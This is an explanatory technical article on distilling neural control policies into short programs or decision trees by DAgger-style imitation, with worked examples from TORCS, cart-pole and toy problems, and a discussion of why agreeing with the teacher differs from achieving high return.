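# Distilling a neural policy into a program by imitation, and the representation gap between teacher and student

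## What does it mean to distil a neural policy into a program, and why do it?

Distilling a neural policy into a program means taking a neural network that already performs a task, such as playing a game, balancing a machine or driving a simulated car, and finding a short program that behaves as much like it as possible. The network is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Its behaviour depends on many thousands of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them what the network will do in a given situation. A person can read a program of a few lines, and other software can sometimes prove things about it.

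Researchers call the network the teacher, or oracle, and the program the student. A compact definition appears in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), a paper about simulated creatures that pass on what they have learned. Record the network $\pi$ in situations $p_1, \dots, p_n$, fix a set $M$ of permitted programs, and look for the program that agrees with the network most often:

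$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} \; \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : m(p_i) = \pi(p_i) \,\}\bigr|$$

When an action is a number, such as the angle of a steering wheel, exact agreement is unrealistic, so researchers minimise the distance between the policy's output and the program's instead. Most of the difficulty is in choosing $M$, the set of allowed programs.

### A car with 29 sensors

The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS), a driving game that researchers have long used as a test bed, is a good example. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) used its practice mode, which has no pit stops or race strategy. At each time step, the driver receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the accelerator and the steering. Without the detectors for rival cars, the usual TORCS readings listed in *Parameter Sharing Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Multi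 Agent Driving Behaviors* (2018) add up to 29: the car's angle to the track, 19 range finders that measure the distance to the track edge, the car's position across the track, three speeds, the spin of four wheels, and the engine's revolutions per minute.

The full situation of car and track at one moment is the state, and what the driver does is the action. A policy is a rule that maps what the driver observes to an action. After each action the game pays a reward. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, write the usual TORCS reward as

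$$r = V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|,$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line. Speed along the track earns reward, while sideways speed and drift from the centre cost it. Suppose $d$ is scaled so that the track's edge is at 1. A car doing 100 straight down the middle then earns 100 per step, and the same car halfway to the edge earns 50.

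The return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so a policy's expected return is $\mathbf{E}[\sum_i \gamma^i r_i]$. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high return. In a neural policy, the rule is a network. The one that Verma and colleagues trained took 29 numbers as input and produced two. It had three layers of 600 nodes each, plus some smaller ones, and fully connecting two layers of that size takes 360,000 weights.

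Here, tidied into plainer notation, is the program for the accelerator that Verma and colleagues distilled from such a network on a track called Aalborg:

```
if TrackPos is between -0.001 and 0.001
    then target = 0.44
    else target = 0.40

accelerator =  3.97 * (target - RPM now)
            +  0.01 * (sum of target - RPM, last five readings)
            + 48.79 * (RPM one step ago - RPM now)
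```

The program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 when the car is on the centre line and 0.40 anywhere else, with engine speed rescaled to between 0 and 1. It adjusts the accelerator to reach that speed without overshooting. The program reads two of the 29 sensors.

The last three lines are a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard engineering method for holding a quantity near a target. The proportional term depends on the present error, so an engine well below its target gets more throttle. The integral term adds up recent errors and corrects a small shortfall that persists. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, and counteracts the other two when the error is shrinking quickly. If the target is 0.40 and the engine has been steady at 0.36, the proportional term gives about 0.16, the integral term almost nothing and the derivative term zero,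 so the driver presses the accelerator lightly. If the engine was instead at 0.35 one step earlier, it is already speeding up fast enough. The derivative term then contributes −0.49 and the total falls to about −0.33, which is below the accelerator's range, so the throttle closes.

Reading the program reveals a good deal about how it drives. *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (2013), the game's manual, defines TrackPos as 0 on the centre line and 1 or −1 at the edges. On a track ten metres wide, the higher target therefore applies only inside a strip one centimetre across, where the car will hardly ever be, so the `if` seems to have almost no effect. Consistent with this, a variant of the method that forbade `if` produced a driver about six seconds a lap slower on Aalborg and practically no slower on an easier track. The accompanying steering program is a single PID controller with TrackPos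 as its only input and 0 as its target. Neither program reads a range finder, so the driver cannot detect a bend ahead. A few minutes spent inspecting the network would not have revealed this.

### Grammars and sketches

The program has this shape because its authors arranged that it should. The set $M$ of permitted programs comes from a domain-specific language, a small programming language built for one kind of task, and a grammar defines the language. A grammar is a list of rewriting rules. One starts from a single symbol and keeps replacing symbols by the rules until only finished program text is left. For TORCS the start symbol is $E$, and the two central rules are

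$$E \to C \qquad\qquad E \to \textbf{if } B \textbf{ then } E \textbf{ else } E$$

where $C$ is a PID controller and $B$ a condition. Apply the second rule once and then the first rule twice, and the result is a program with one test and two controllers, like the one above. Further rules say what may stand in for $B$: a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings that must exceed zero, or several of these joined by "and" or "or". If no sequence of rules leads to a program, that program does not exist as far as the search is concerned.

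Verma and colleagues began with a much broader language, which had arithmetic, access to past readings and an operation for summing over them. They then narrowed it with a sketch, a partial program or restricted grammar that fixes the outline and leaves holes to be filled. Their sketch for TORCS encodes an engineer's prior knowledge that switching between a few PID controllers tends to drive a car acceptably. It leaves open the choice of sensors, the conditions for switching and the values of the constants. Without the sketch, a twelve-hour search in the broad language produced no program that could complete a lap on either of two tracks.

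### Three kinds of student

One common kind of student is a program that switches between controllers, which suits tasks in which actions vary smoothly. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) later simplified these programs by making the controller a library function, so that the program only has to specify a sensor, a target and three gains.

A decision tree starts at a root, compares one reading with a threshold, goes left or right, and repeats until it reaches a leaf, which names an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, chose trees because they can grow as large as a task demands but contain only simple tests, which makes them easy for software to check. A tree with one test and two leaves achieved a perfect score on cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving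 cart. For the video game Pong, they needed a tree with 769 nodes.

The cart-pole case also shows how much similar program languages can differ in what they express simply. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) report a cart-pole program that is likewise a single `if`, but its condition tests a weighted sum of all four readings (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn). An ordinary decision tree tests one reading at a time, so it would have to approximate that slanting boundary with a staircase of tests.

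Unlike a tree or a controller program of this kind, a state machine can keep track of what it has done. It has a finite set of modes, an action rule for each mode, and conditions for switching modes, so the current mode serves as a memory. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies That Inductively Generalize*, illustrate this with a car boxed in between two parked cars. In one mode, the car drives forward and to the left until it is within 0.31 of the car in front. In the next, it reverses to the right until it is within 0.33 of the car behind, then switches back to the first mode. Once the car is far enough out, a last mode straightens it. The same modes work whether the car needs to go back and forth twice or ten times. Inala and colleagues needed at most four modes for any of their tasks, and they say that tasks with many modes would require different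 algorithms.

### Why copy a teacher instead of searching for a good program

Trying programs and keeping the one with the highest return is a poor way to find one that drives well, because a small edit may change the return a lot or not measurably. Reversing the sign of the steering formula sends the car towards the wall within moments, while slightly changing the width of that one-centimetre strip has no measurable effect. Verma and colleagues describe the return as varying irregularly between similar programs, so a search that moves by small steps gets little indication of where to go.

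Neural networks are easier to train directly than programs because their output changes smoothly with their weights. A training algorithm can therefore compute the gradient, the direction in which to adjust all the weights to raise the return. Programs involve discrete choices, such as whether to include an `if` or whether a formula reads RPM or TrackPos. Verma and colleagues (2019) note that policy gradients for such choices are hard to compute and may not exist. Searching without gradients is inefficient too. According to Hu and colleagues, it discards the driving data from each candidate once the candidate has been scored, and it needs a second optimiser to set the constants. Newer methods, including theirs, do use gradients, by training a weighted blend of many programs and then selecting one. That selection can lose much of the performance, so the difficulty largely remains.

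A teacher changes the problem. Return is one figure for a whole lap, and it says nothing about which of several thousand decisions was at fault. The teacher supplies a target for each decision separately. Write $e$ for the candidate program, $e_{\mathcal N}$ for the network and $\mathcal H$ for a collection of recorded sensor histories; the search then tries to reduce

$$d(e_{\mathcal N}, e) = \sum_{h \in \mathcal H} \lVert e(h) - e_{\mathcal N}(h) \rVert .$$

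Computing this sum doesn't require driving the car, and the sum changes gradually as the constants change. The recorded histories have to include the difficult situations that the program itself gets into. Most of this work follows DAgger, a procedure designed to include them.

Verma and colleagues tested the difference by running their search on two tracks, with and without a teacher. Lap times are in minutes and seconds.

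| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program found with the teacher | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program found without a teacher | 2:07.09 | none within 12 hours |

The effect is large, although the evidence comes from only two tracks and one search procedure, and somebody has to train the teacher first. Besides imitating the teacher, the search ran each new program on the track and stopped once the reward no longer improved. The table also shows that on Aalborg the program takes 49 seconds longer per lap than the network it was copying. Researchers call this kind of shortfall, measured in return, the distillation gap.

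### What people hope to get from it

The most common reason given for accepting a slower car is that a person can read the program and perhaps correct it by hand. This is easy to believe of the short accelerator program above, but harder to believe in general. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree of 9,757 nodes, which few people would call readable. Distilled trees often need cutting back before they are useful to a reader, which is the motivation for *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026). There is little evidence from actual readers. Verma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that interpretability cannot easily be demonstrated by experiment, and *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which applies similar programs to scheduling, leaves studies with human subjects to future work.

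Formal checking is a more definite aim. An engineer states a property, such as that the paddle in a simple version of Pong never misses the ball, and a solver either proves it for every case the model covers or produces a counterexample. A tree or a short controller program breaks down into simple pieces that solvers handle well. The networks of the time were often too big for them. Verma and colleagues noted that one leading tool had been tested on networks at most 300 nodes wide, half the width of theirs.

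People also hope that a short program will generalize better to new tasks, such as a different race track or a tighter parking space, because it has few constants to overfit to the training tasks. Early experiments seemed to support this, but Rajabpour and colleagues reran several of them and dispute how much of the advantage came from using programs. All three benefits are best treated as claims to test.

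Each of them depends on keeping the student's language small, but a small language may contain no program that behaves as the teacher does. This mismatch is called the representation gap. When it occurs, even the closest imitation the language allows may perform badly.

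## How does DAgger-style imitation turn a teacher's actions into a program?

A program can fail to behave like its teacher even when its language is expressive enough, because its training examples don't cover the situations it will face. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, records each state the teacher visits and the action it takes there, then searches for a program that reproduces those pairs. A good teacher rarely reaches bad states, so the recordings contain very few examples of how to recover from them.

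### How small errors compound

Let an episode last $T$ steps, and suppose the student picks a different action from the teacher in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the teacher visits. If mistakes had no after-effects, the student would make about $T\epsilon$ of them per episode. But a car that turns slightly late ends up nearer the wall than the teacher ever was. The student has no example to follow there, so it is likely to err again and drift further. In the worst case one mistake spoils every step that remains. With errors spread evenly over the episode, the expected damage is then at most about

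$$\epsilon\,\bigl(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\bigr) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon T^2,$$

and if the errors fall early it can be up to twice that. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound as

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\epsilon .$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of an episode, so lower is better, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Doubling the length of an episode can quadruple the extra cost.

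They also quote a formula for a very simple case, in which a learner predicts each item of a two-valued sequence from the item before it. If the learner errs 1% of the time when its input is correct, the formula gives about 29 mistakes over 100 steps, compared with one if mistakes did not carry forward. Each output becomes the next input, so after one error the outputs stay wrong until a second error flips them back.

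Adding more recordings of the teacher doesn't necessarily help. Ross and his co-authors trained a simple linear controller to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space with no barriers. When they trained it only on a human expert's laps, it fell off at about the same rate no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were nearly identical. In Super Mario Bros., a player trained only on its teacher's recordings often got stuck against obstacles. The teacher always jumped from a good distance away, so the data had no examples of standing right next to an obstacle.

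### DAgger, step by step

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) changes where the examples come from. The student's own behaviour determines which states enter the data, and the teacher supplies the action for each. Write $\pi^*$ for the teacher and $\hat\pi_i$ for the student in round $i$. Each round has four steps:

1. Run some episodes. At each time step, carry out the teacher's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the student's action otherwise.
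2. Relabel. For every state visited, store the action the teacher would take there, whichever of the two was in control.
3. Aggregate. Add these pairs to all the pairs from earlier rounds.
4. Fit a new student, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, to the whole collection.

After the last round, test all the students on fresh episodes and return the best one, which need not be the latest.

The numbers $\beta_i$ are the mixing schedule. Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the teacher has full control in the first round and no initial student is needed. The simplest schedule then sets $\beta$ to zero from the second round on. A more gradual one halves $\beta$ every round, which keeps a poor early student from filling the data with states that a better student would never reach. The theory only requires the average of the $\beta_i$ to shrink towards zero. On Mario, there was little difference between these two schedules.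 The character travelled an average distance of 3,030 per stage with halving and 2,980 with the immediate drop to zero, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. A schedule that multiplied $\beta$ by 0.9 each round learned much more slowly.

In the kart game, DAgger used one lap of about 1,000 examples per round. The kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen. With an earlier method, which ended up with a random mixture of policies, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after twenty rounds.

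### Two rounds on an invented road

A toy road with four cells illustrates the method. Cell 0 is the centre line, cells 1 and 2 lie to its right, and cell 3 is a ditch that ends the run. A lap takes 20 steps. At each step the driver either goes straight, which keeps the car in its cell, or steers left, which moves it one cell towards the centre. After steps 5, 10 and 15, a gust pushes the car one cell to the right. The teacher goes straight in cell 0 and steers left everywhere else.

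The student's language contains `always straight`, `always left`, and programs with a single `if` that compares the cell number with a threshold. To keep programs short, the fitting procedure accepts an `if` only when it raises agreement with the teacher by at least 20 percentage points.

In round one the teacher drives, spending 17 steps in cell 0 and three in cell 1, one after each gust. The program `always straight` matches the teacher's action on 85% of these steps. Adding the right `if` would raise agreement to 100%, but a gain of 15 points is too small to justify the extra branch, so the first student is `always straight`. Recording another hundred of the teacher's laps wouldn't change this result, because each lap has the same proportion of steps in each cell.

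In round two, `always straight` drives the car. The first gust moves the car to cell 1, where it stays until the second gust moves it to cell 2. The third gust puts it in the ditch. The teacher then labels the 15 states along the way.

| Cell | Teacher's action | Steps in round 1 | Steps in round 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | straight | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| 1 | left | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | left | 0 | 5 | 5 |

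The student matched the teacher's action on 85% of the teacher's states, but on only 33% of the states it reached itself. On the pooled data it scores 22 out of 35, or 63%. The program `if cell >= 1 then left else straight` scores 100%, which is 37 points higher, so the fitting procedure now accepts it. On the next lap, the new program takes the same action as the teacher at every step.

### What the bound says

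Under certain conditions, Ross and his co-authors prove that after enough rounds at least one student in the sequence satisfies

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\epsilon + O(1).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is measured on the states pooled from all the rounds, rather than on the teacher's states. It is the average loss per step of the single student in the permitted class that best imitates the teacher on those states, with each disagreement counting for at least 1. The $O(1)$ term does not grow with $T$, and "enough" rounds means roughly $uT$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

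The quantity $u$ is the most that a single student action, in any state, can raise the remaining cost of an episode if the teacher acts from then on, compared with the teacher acting throughout. On the toy road, each step away from the centre line has a cost of 1. Going straight in cell 1 adds one such step, while going straight in cell 2 just as a gust arrives means spending the rest of the lap off the centre line.

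Suppose the student drives until some step $t$ and the teacher finishes the lap. Moving the switch one step later changes the total only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most $u$. They disagree with probability $\epsilon$ on average, and it takes $T$ such moves to go from a lap driven entirely by the teacher to one driven entirely by the student, so the totals for those two laps differ by at most $uT\epsilon$. Only disagreements in states the student reaches count, so the data have to come from those states.

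For an episode of 1,000 steps with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $u = 3$, the extra cost under DAgger is at most 30, plus the constant. With the same error rate on the teacher's own states, the bound for plain copying is 10,000, which is uninformative because the total cost cannot exceed 1,000. But if one mistake can ruin the whole episode, $u$ is about as large as $T$, and DAgger's bound is equally uninformative.

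This result is limited in two ways when the student is a program. First, $\epsilon$ is a minimum over the permitted class. If the best program in the language still disagrees with the teacher in 5% of the pooled states, further rounds on similar states cannot remove that error, and the bound in the example above rises to 150. Second, the proof needs a strongly convex loss (roughly, a bowl-shaped error surface with a single lowest point) or some other guarantee that the successive students do well on average. Bastani and colleagues point out that decision trees have no convex loss, so no known procedure for them provides this guarantee. Programs with discrete choices of sensors and branches have the same difficulty. For them, the theorem is a reason to try DAgger, but the evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

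The teacher also has to choose good actions in states it would never have reached by itself. Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*, checked this before using a similar method to compress translation software. They had a small student network begin each translation and the large teacher finish it. These combined translations scored 31.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 28.6 for the student alone and 33.8 for the teacher alone, so the teacher could evidently make up for some of the student's mistakes. A network that learned to drive by itself may do worse on a line it has seldom taken, which could easily be tested by having it take over from the student partway through a drive.

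### When plain copying is enough

Later theory weakens the case against behaviour cloning, but only slightly for programs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the student's shortfall need not grow quadratically with episode length. Their version of cloning uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a student for giving low probability to the action the teacher took. For a given number of recorded episodes, the shortfall grows only linearly with episode length, provided that the student's class contains the teacher, the teacher is deterministic, and the same policy is used at every time step. Without further assumptions, querying the teacher interactively cannot improve on that. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the clones worse when reward was rescaled for episode length.

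A restricted program language tends to violate the first of those conditions. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) notes that when the class does not contain the teacher, errors can compound again even in simple problems.

Noise is another reason to query the teacher. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a teacher whose action comes from an unwanted source with probability $\eta$, and a student that should match the teacher without this noise. The number of episodes needed to learn from recordings alone can then grow like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, where $T$ is the episode length. At $\eta = 0.05$, that factor is about 170 for episodes of 100 steps and more than $10^{22}$ for 1,000 steps. Interactive queries reduce the requirement to a polynomial in $T$. These are worst cases, and the teacher of a program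 is usually a fixed network that gives the same answer every time, so the missing teacher policy seems a more serious concern for program distillation.

### Neurally Directed Program Search

Verma and colleagues adapted DAgger to programs with Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), the method that produced the TORCS drivers. NDPS takes the simulator, a trained network and a sketch as inputs.

The network first drives one lap, which provides the initial sensor histories and actions. NDPS then generates a pool of programs that fit the sketch and roughly imitate the network, test-drives them all, and starts the search from the one with the highest reward. Verma and colleagues found the results quite sensitive to this starting point. The search then proceeds in rounds.

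1. **Input augmentation.** The current program drives a lap. NDPS passes every observation from that lap to the network and adds the network's actions to the data. If the program steered into a wall, the data now include what the network would have done on the way there.
2. **Template enumeration.** NDPS replaces the program's constants with blanks, removes some of its parts, and regrows them using the rules of the sketch, shorter versions first. From the accelerator program, it might drop the test on TrackPos and put a test on another sensor in its place. The results are templates, programs whose structure is complete but whose numbers are missing.
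3. **Fitting the constants.** For each template, Bayesian optimisation looks for the numbers that bring the program's outputs closest to the network's. This technique builds a statistical model from the values tried so far and uses it to choose which to try next, so it needs no gradient.
4. **Local search.** The closest program in this neighbourhood becomes the new candidate.
5. **Stopping.** The candidate drives a lap. If it earns more reward than its predecessor, another round begins. Otherwise NDPS stops and returns the predecessor.

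DAgger refits its student to all the data each round and evaluates the students at the end. NDPS instead edits its current program, using the simulator's reward to choose the starting program and to decide when to stop. Verma and colleagues say their aim is to find the program with the highest reward, and that imitating the network only guides the search. The stopping rule guards against accepting a program that imitates the network better but drives worse. However, because the search ends at the first round with a disappointing reward, NDPS cannot pass through a worse program to reach a better one.

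Programs could have up to five nested `if` statements. When two programs had lap times within a second of each other, the one with fewer `if`s was chosen, because the car's starting position alone could cause a difference that small.

### Which parts of NDPS matter

Verma and colleagues removed the components one at a time and gave each search twelve hours. Lap times are in minutes and seconds, and rewards are averages per time step.

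| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 lap | Reward | Aalborg lap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54.27 | 118.39 | 1:49.66 | 71.23 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 115.32 | 2:38.87 | 54.91 |
| NDPS without `if` | 1:01.60 | 115.25 | 2:45.13 | 52.81 |
| NDPS without a teacher | 2:07.09 | 58.72 | none | – |
| NDPS without input augmentation | none | – | none | – |
| NDPS without the sketch | none | – | none | – |

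Removing input augmentation makes NDPS close to behaviour cloning, and no program from that search completed a lap on either track. On the easier track, this was worse than having no teacher, since the search that used reward alone produced a program that finished. Verma and colleagues explain that the program had no guidance once it strayed even slightly from the network's line, which is an example of compounding errors.

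The `if` statements contributed little on either track, so nearly all the performance came from single PID controllers with well-chosen constants.

The table gives one figure per entry and doesn't show how much results vary across repeated searches, so small differences are weak evidence. The failures are harder to attribute to chance because they occurred on both tracks.

### Other ways to fit the program

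Fitting the program to the labelled data is a separate step from collecting it, and researchers have tried several methods. Bayesian optimisation suits continuous actions such as steering. For games with two or three possible actions, Verma and colleagues did better with a constraint solver. For each recorded input, they added a weighted constraint that the program's output match the network's, and the solver searched for a program that satisfied constraints with the highest total weight it could find. On cart-pole, this raised the average reward from 143 to 183 out of a possible 200, compared with the network's 198. The solver did not scale to continuous actions.

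Decision trees can be fitted much faster. Bastani and colleagues use CART, a standard algorithm that finds the sensor and threshold that best separate the recorded actions, splits the data there, and repeats this on each part. On the toy road's pooled data, it would find the boundary between cells 0 and 1 at the first split. Their method, VIPER, queries the teacher on states the student visits, as NDPS does, and trains a new tree on all the data each round. It also gives more weight to states where a mistake would do more harm.

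A recent alternative avoids running a new search for each teacher. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, reads 64 pairs of inputs and actions and writes a formula that would produce those actions from those inputs. Its designers trained it on 450,100 randomly generated formulas, so they knew the right answer for every example. Training took more than a day on one high-end processor, but each distillation then took 0.63 seconds, or 4.08 seconds with a more thorough decoding method. On 243 simulated creatures, both decoding methods were more accurate on average than a genetic algorithm that ran for 45 minutes.

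This method queries the teacher on random inputs, with each of the eleven readings anywhere between 0 and 1, rather than on the states the student reaches. It measures accuracy on more inputs of the same kind. The data therefore doesn't depend on the teacher's own path, but it also doesn't focus on the situations the student will meet. This may be good enough for creatures with eleven simple senses, but most random combinations of readings from a racing car's 19 range finders would not match any possible position on a track.

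A large language model can also write the program directly. In *Program Distillation* (2026), the model refines its decision programs over repeated rounds, and the finished programs run without it. They averaged a normalised score of 0.728 over 27 control tasks, higher than PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. This is a looser sense of distillation than copying a trained policy action by action, because the teacher passes on its reasoning as code.

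*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) stays closer to DAgger and uses a much larger search. It tries replacing the expression at each position in the current program with every expression the language allows up to a fixed depth. The replacement can contain the old expression, so the program can grow well beyond what one search could reach. Scoring the candidates needs only the stored data, which makes very large searches practical. Between searches, the latest program runs for a few episodes, and the teacher labels the states it visited.

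The test was to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. In one experiment the teacher was a hand-written program, which the language could certainly express. After ten rounds the search had found an effective policy but not the original one, probably because some regions of the state space contained few examples. In another the teacher was a neural network, and four rounds were enough to find this:

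```
torque = x1 * cos(exp(sign(x3 - 1 + exp(x2)^2)))
```

Here `x1` and `x2` encode the pendulum's angle, and `x3` is its speed of rotation. Since `sign` gives 1 or −1 (leaving aside an exact zero), the cosine can only be about −0.91 or 0.93, so the program works as an `if` that chooses between two multiples of `x1`. By round 56, the search had produced a 121-token program that resembled the network more closely, but it was much harder to read and controlled the pendulum only slightly better.

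## Why is agreeing with the teacher most often not the same as acting well?

On the pendulum, closer copying brought only slightly better control, but the gap between copying well and acting well can be much larger. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) used a DAgger-style loop to distill cart-pole networks into ordered lists of rules. Lists of about nine rules agreed with the networks in roughly 90% of test states but scored only about 210, while the networks scored about 490.

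Disagreeing with the teacher can also be harmless. In the same study's small grid world, where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, the distilled programs departed from the teacher's preferred action on about 5% of state visits and earned slightly more reward than the teacher.

A count of disagreements treats every state alike. A driver who drifts slightly on a wide, straight road can correct this a moment later, but the same drift on a mountain bend may cause a crash. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe an extreme case in which a student learns to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert just keeps the wheel straight, which is easy to imitate. A student that drives off the cliff immediately can therefore agree with the expert almost all the time.

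### The cost of a single mistake

A better measure looks at how much return each action gives up. Let $V_t(s)$ be the return the teacher can expect from state $s$ at time $t$ onwards. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected return if action $a$ comes first and the teacher takes over afterwards. Bastani and colleagues define the loss of a student $\pi$ in that state as

$$\ell_t(s,\pi) = V_t(s) - Q_t(s,\pi(s)).$$

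The loss is zero where the student picks the teacher's action, small where picking a different action hardly matters, and negative where the student's action is better than the teacher's.

Added up along the student's own episodes, these losses give exactly the difference in return. Follow the student through states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ with rewards $r_0, r_1, \dots$ for $T$ steps. If the teacher took over after the student's action in $s_t$, it would collect $r_t$ and then whatever it could still earn from $s_{t+1}$. On average, then, $Q_t(s_t,\pi(s_t)) = r_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$, and the expected sum of the losses is the expected value of

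$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(V_t(s_t) - r_t - V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\bigr) = V_0(s_0) - V_T(s_T) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t .$$

Every $V$ between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. No reward remains after the last step, so $V_T = 0$. That leaves the teacher's expected return, $V_0(s_0)$, minus the student's.

We can check this on the toy road with the ditch, where each step off the centre line costs 1 and a car in the ditch stays off the line for the rest of the lap. The teacher's lap costs 3 and the lap of `always straight` costs 15. The program disagrees with the teacher ten times on the way to the ditch. Nine of those disagreements cost 1 each, because the teacher could still have brought the car back, only one step later. The tenth, going straight in cell 2 as the third gust arrives, costs 3. Together they cost 12, the difference between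 the two laps.

### Q-DAgger and its bound

This loss is awkward to minimise directly, because it can jump when a program's constants change slightly. Bastani and colleagues therefore replace it with a simpler quantity that is never smaller. For each state they calculate what the worst possible action would cost,

$$\tilde\ell_t(s) = V_t(s) - \min_a Q_t(s,a),$$

and they charge the student this amount for any disagreement there. States where $\tilde\ell_t(s)$ is large are critical states. Q-DAgger is DAgger with this weighted charge in place of a plain count, plus a convex stand-in for the yes-or-no question of whether the student disagrees.

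With $J$ again the expected total cost of an episode (here, minus the return), the two guarantees are

$$\text{DAgger:}\quad J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\epsilon + O(1)$$

$$\text{Q-DAgger:}\quad J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T\epsilon_Q + \tilde O(1).$$

The tilde hides logarithmic factors. With DAgger's $u$, every disagreement counts as much as the worst possible mistake. In Q-DAgger's bound, $\epsilon_Q$ is the lowest average weighted loss that any one program in the language achieves on the pooled states, so each disagreement is already weighted by how bad it is. The result holds with high probability after a number of rounds that grows with $T^2$ and with the square of the largest possible loss.

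Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a mistake reduces total reward by 1 in ordinary states but by 1,000 in a few critical ones. The best program in the language makes mistakes in 5% of the pooled states, none of them critical. DAgger's bound on the lost reward is then 50,000, while Q-DAgger's is 50. If a fifth of those mistakes fall in critical states instead, Q-DAgger's bound rises to 10,040 and becomes useless too.

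The two ways of counting can give very different results. For the key-and-door programs, Garrido-Merchán calculated that a bound based on the number of disagreements allowed a difference in return of about 990, while the actual difference was 0.07. A related bound that weighted each disagreement by its effect on return also came to 0.07, and was tighter than the first bound by a median factor of about 13,700. The calculation required a list of all 16,944 states the agent could reach, which is feasible only for small tasks.

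### A corridor with two prizes

Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which counting disagreements with the teacher leads to choosing the wrong program. In a version with concrete numbers, an agent starts at position 0 of a corridor that runs from −10 to 10, and has 33 steps. At position −9 it can go down through a hatch to a prize of 33. At position 10 there is a prize of 32.5. Position −10 is a dead end with no prize. The episode ends if the agent collects a prize, leaves the dead end, or tries to go down anywhere except at the hatch.

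The teacher walks left to the hatch at −9, goes down and collects 33. It also heads for the hatch from any other starting point between the two ends, since there is always time to get there. The student's language contains only two programs, `always left` and `always right`.

| Policy | Disagreements on its own path | Return | Sum of $V-Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| `always left` | 1 of 11 | 0 | 33 |
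| `always right` | 10 of 11 | 32.5 | 0.5 |

`Always left` copies the teacher perfectly until it walks past the hatch. `Always right` takes the wrong direction ten times, but the first nine steps lose no reward, because the teacher could still turn round and reach the hatch in time. Only the step onto position 10 reduces the reward, by the half-point difference between the prizes.

More data would not help DAgger here. On the teacher's own path, `always left` matches nine actions out of ten and `always right` matches none. Running `always left` adds ten more matches and one more mismatch. A fitting procedure that counts agreement will choose `always left` every round, so `always right` never reaches the final test.

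The conflict arises because neither program can express the teacher's policy. If the language also included `if position = -9 then down else left`, that program would have no disagreements and no loss, so it would be the best choice under both measures. Whenever a language contains the teacher's policy, that policy is optimal under both measures, though the choice of measure can still affect how quickly a search finds it and how compact the resulting program is. The measures can favor different programs when every available program makes some mistakes and the search has to choose which ones to accept.

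### VIPER, step by step

VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction) is the version of Q-DAgger that Bastani and colleagues built for decision trees. Its inputs are the teacher and the teacher's Q-function, which estimates $Q(s,a)$ for every action. Each round collects and pools labelled states as DAgger does, with the teacher in control only in the first round. Two steps follow:

1. **Resample.** Draw a new training set from the pool, choosing each example with probability proportional to its criticality $\tilde\ell(s)$.
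2. **Fit.** Train a tree on the new set with CART.

After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that performs best in a final test, as in DAgger. The Pong experiment used 80 rounds of ten episodes each.

Resampling lets VIPER use CART unchanged. If the worst action lowers the return by 2 in one state and by 0.1 in another, the first state appears about twenty times as often in the training set. Classifying that state correctly therefore reduces the training error more, so CART prioritises it when choosing its limited splits. On average, this has the same effect as rewriting CART to minimise the weighted loss.

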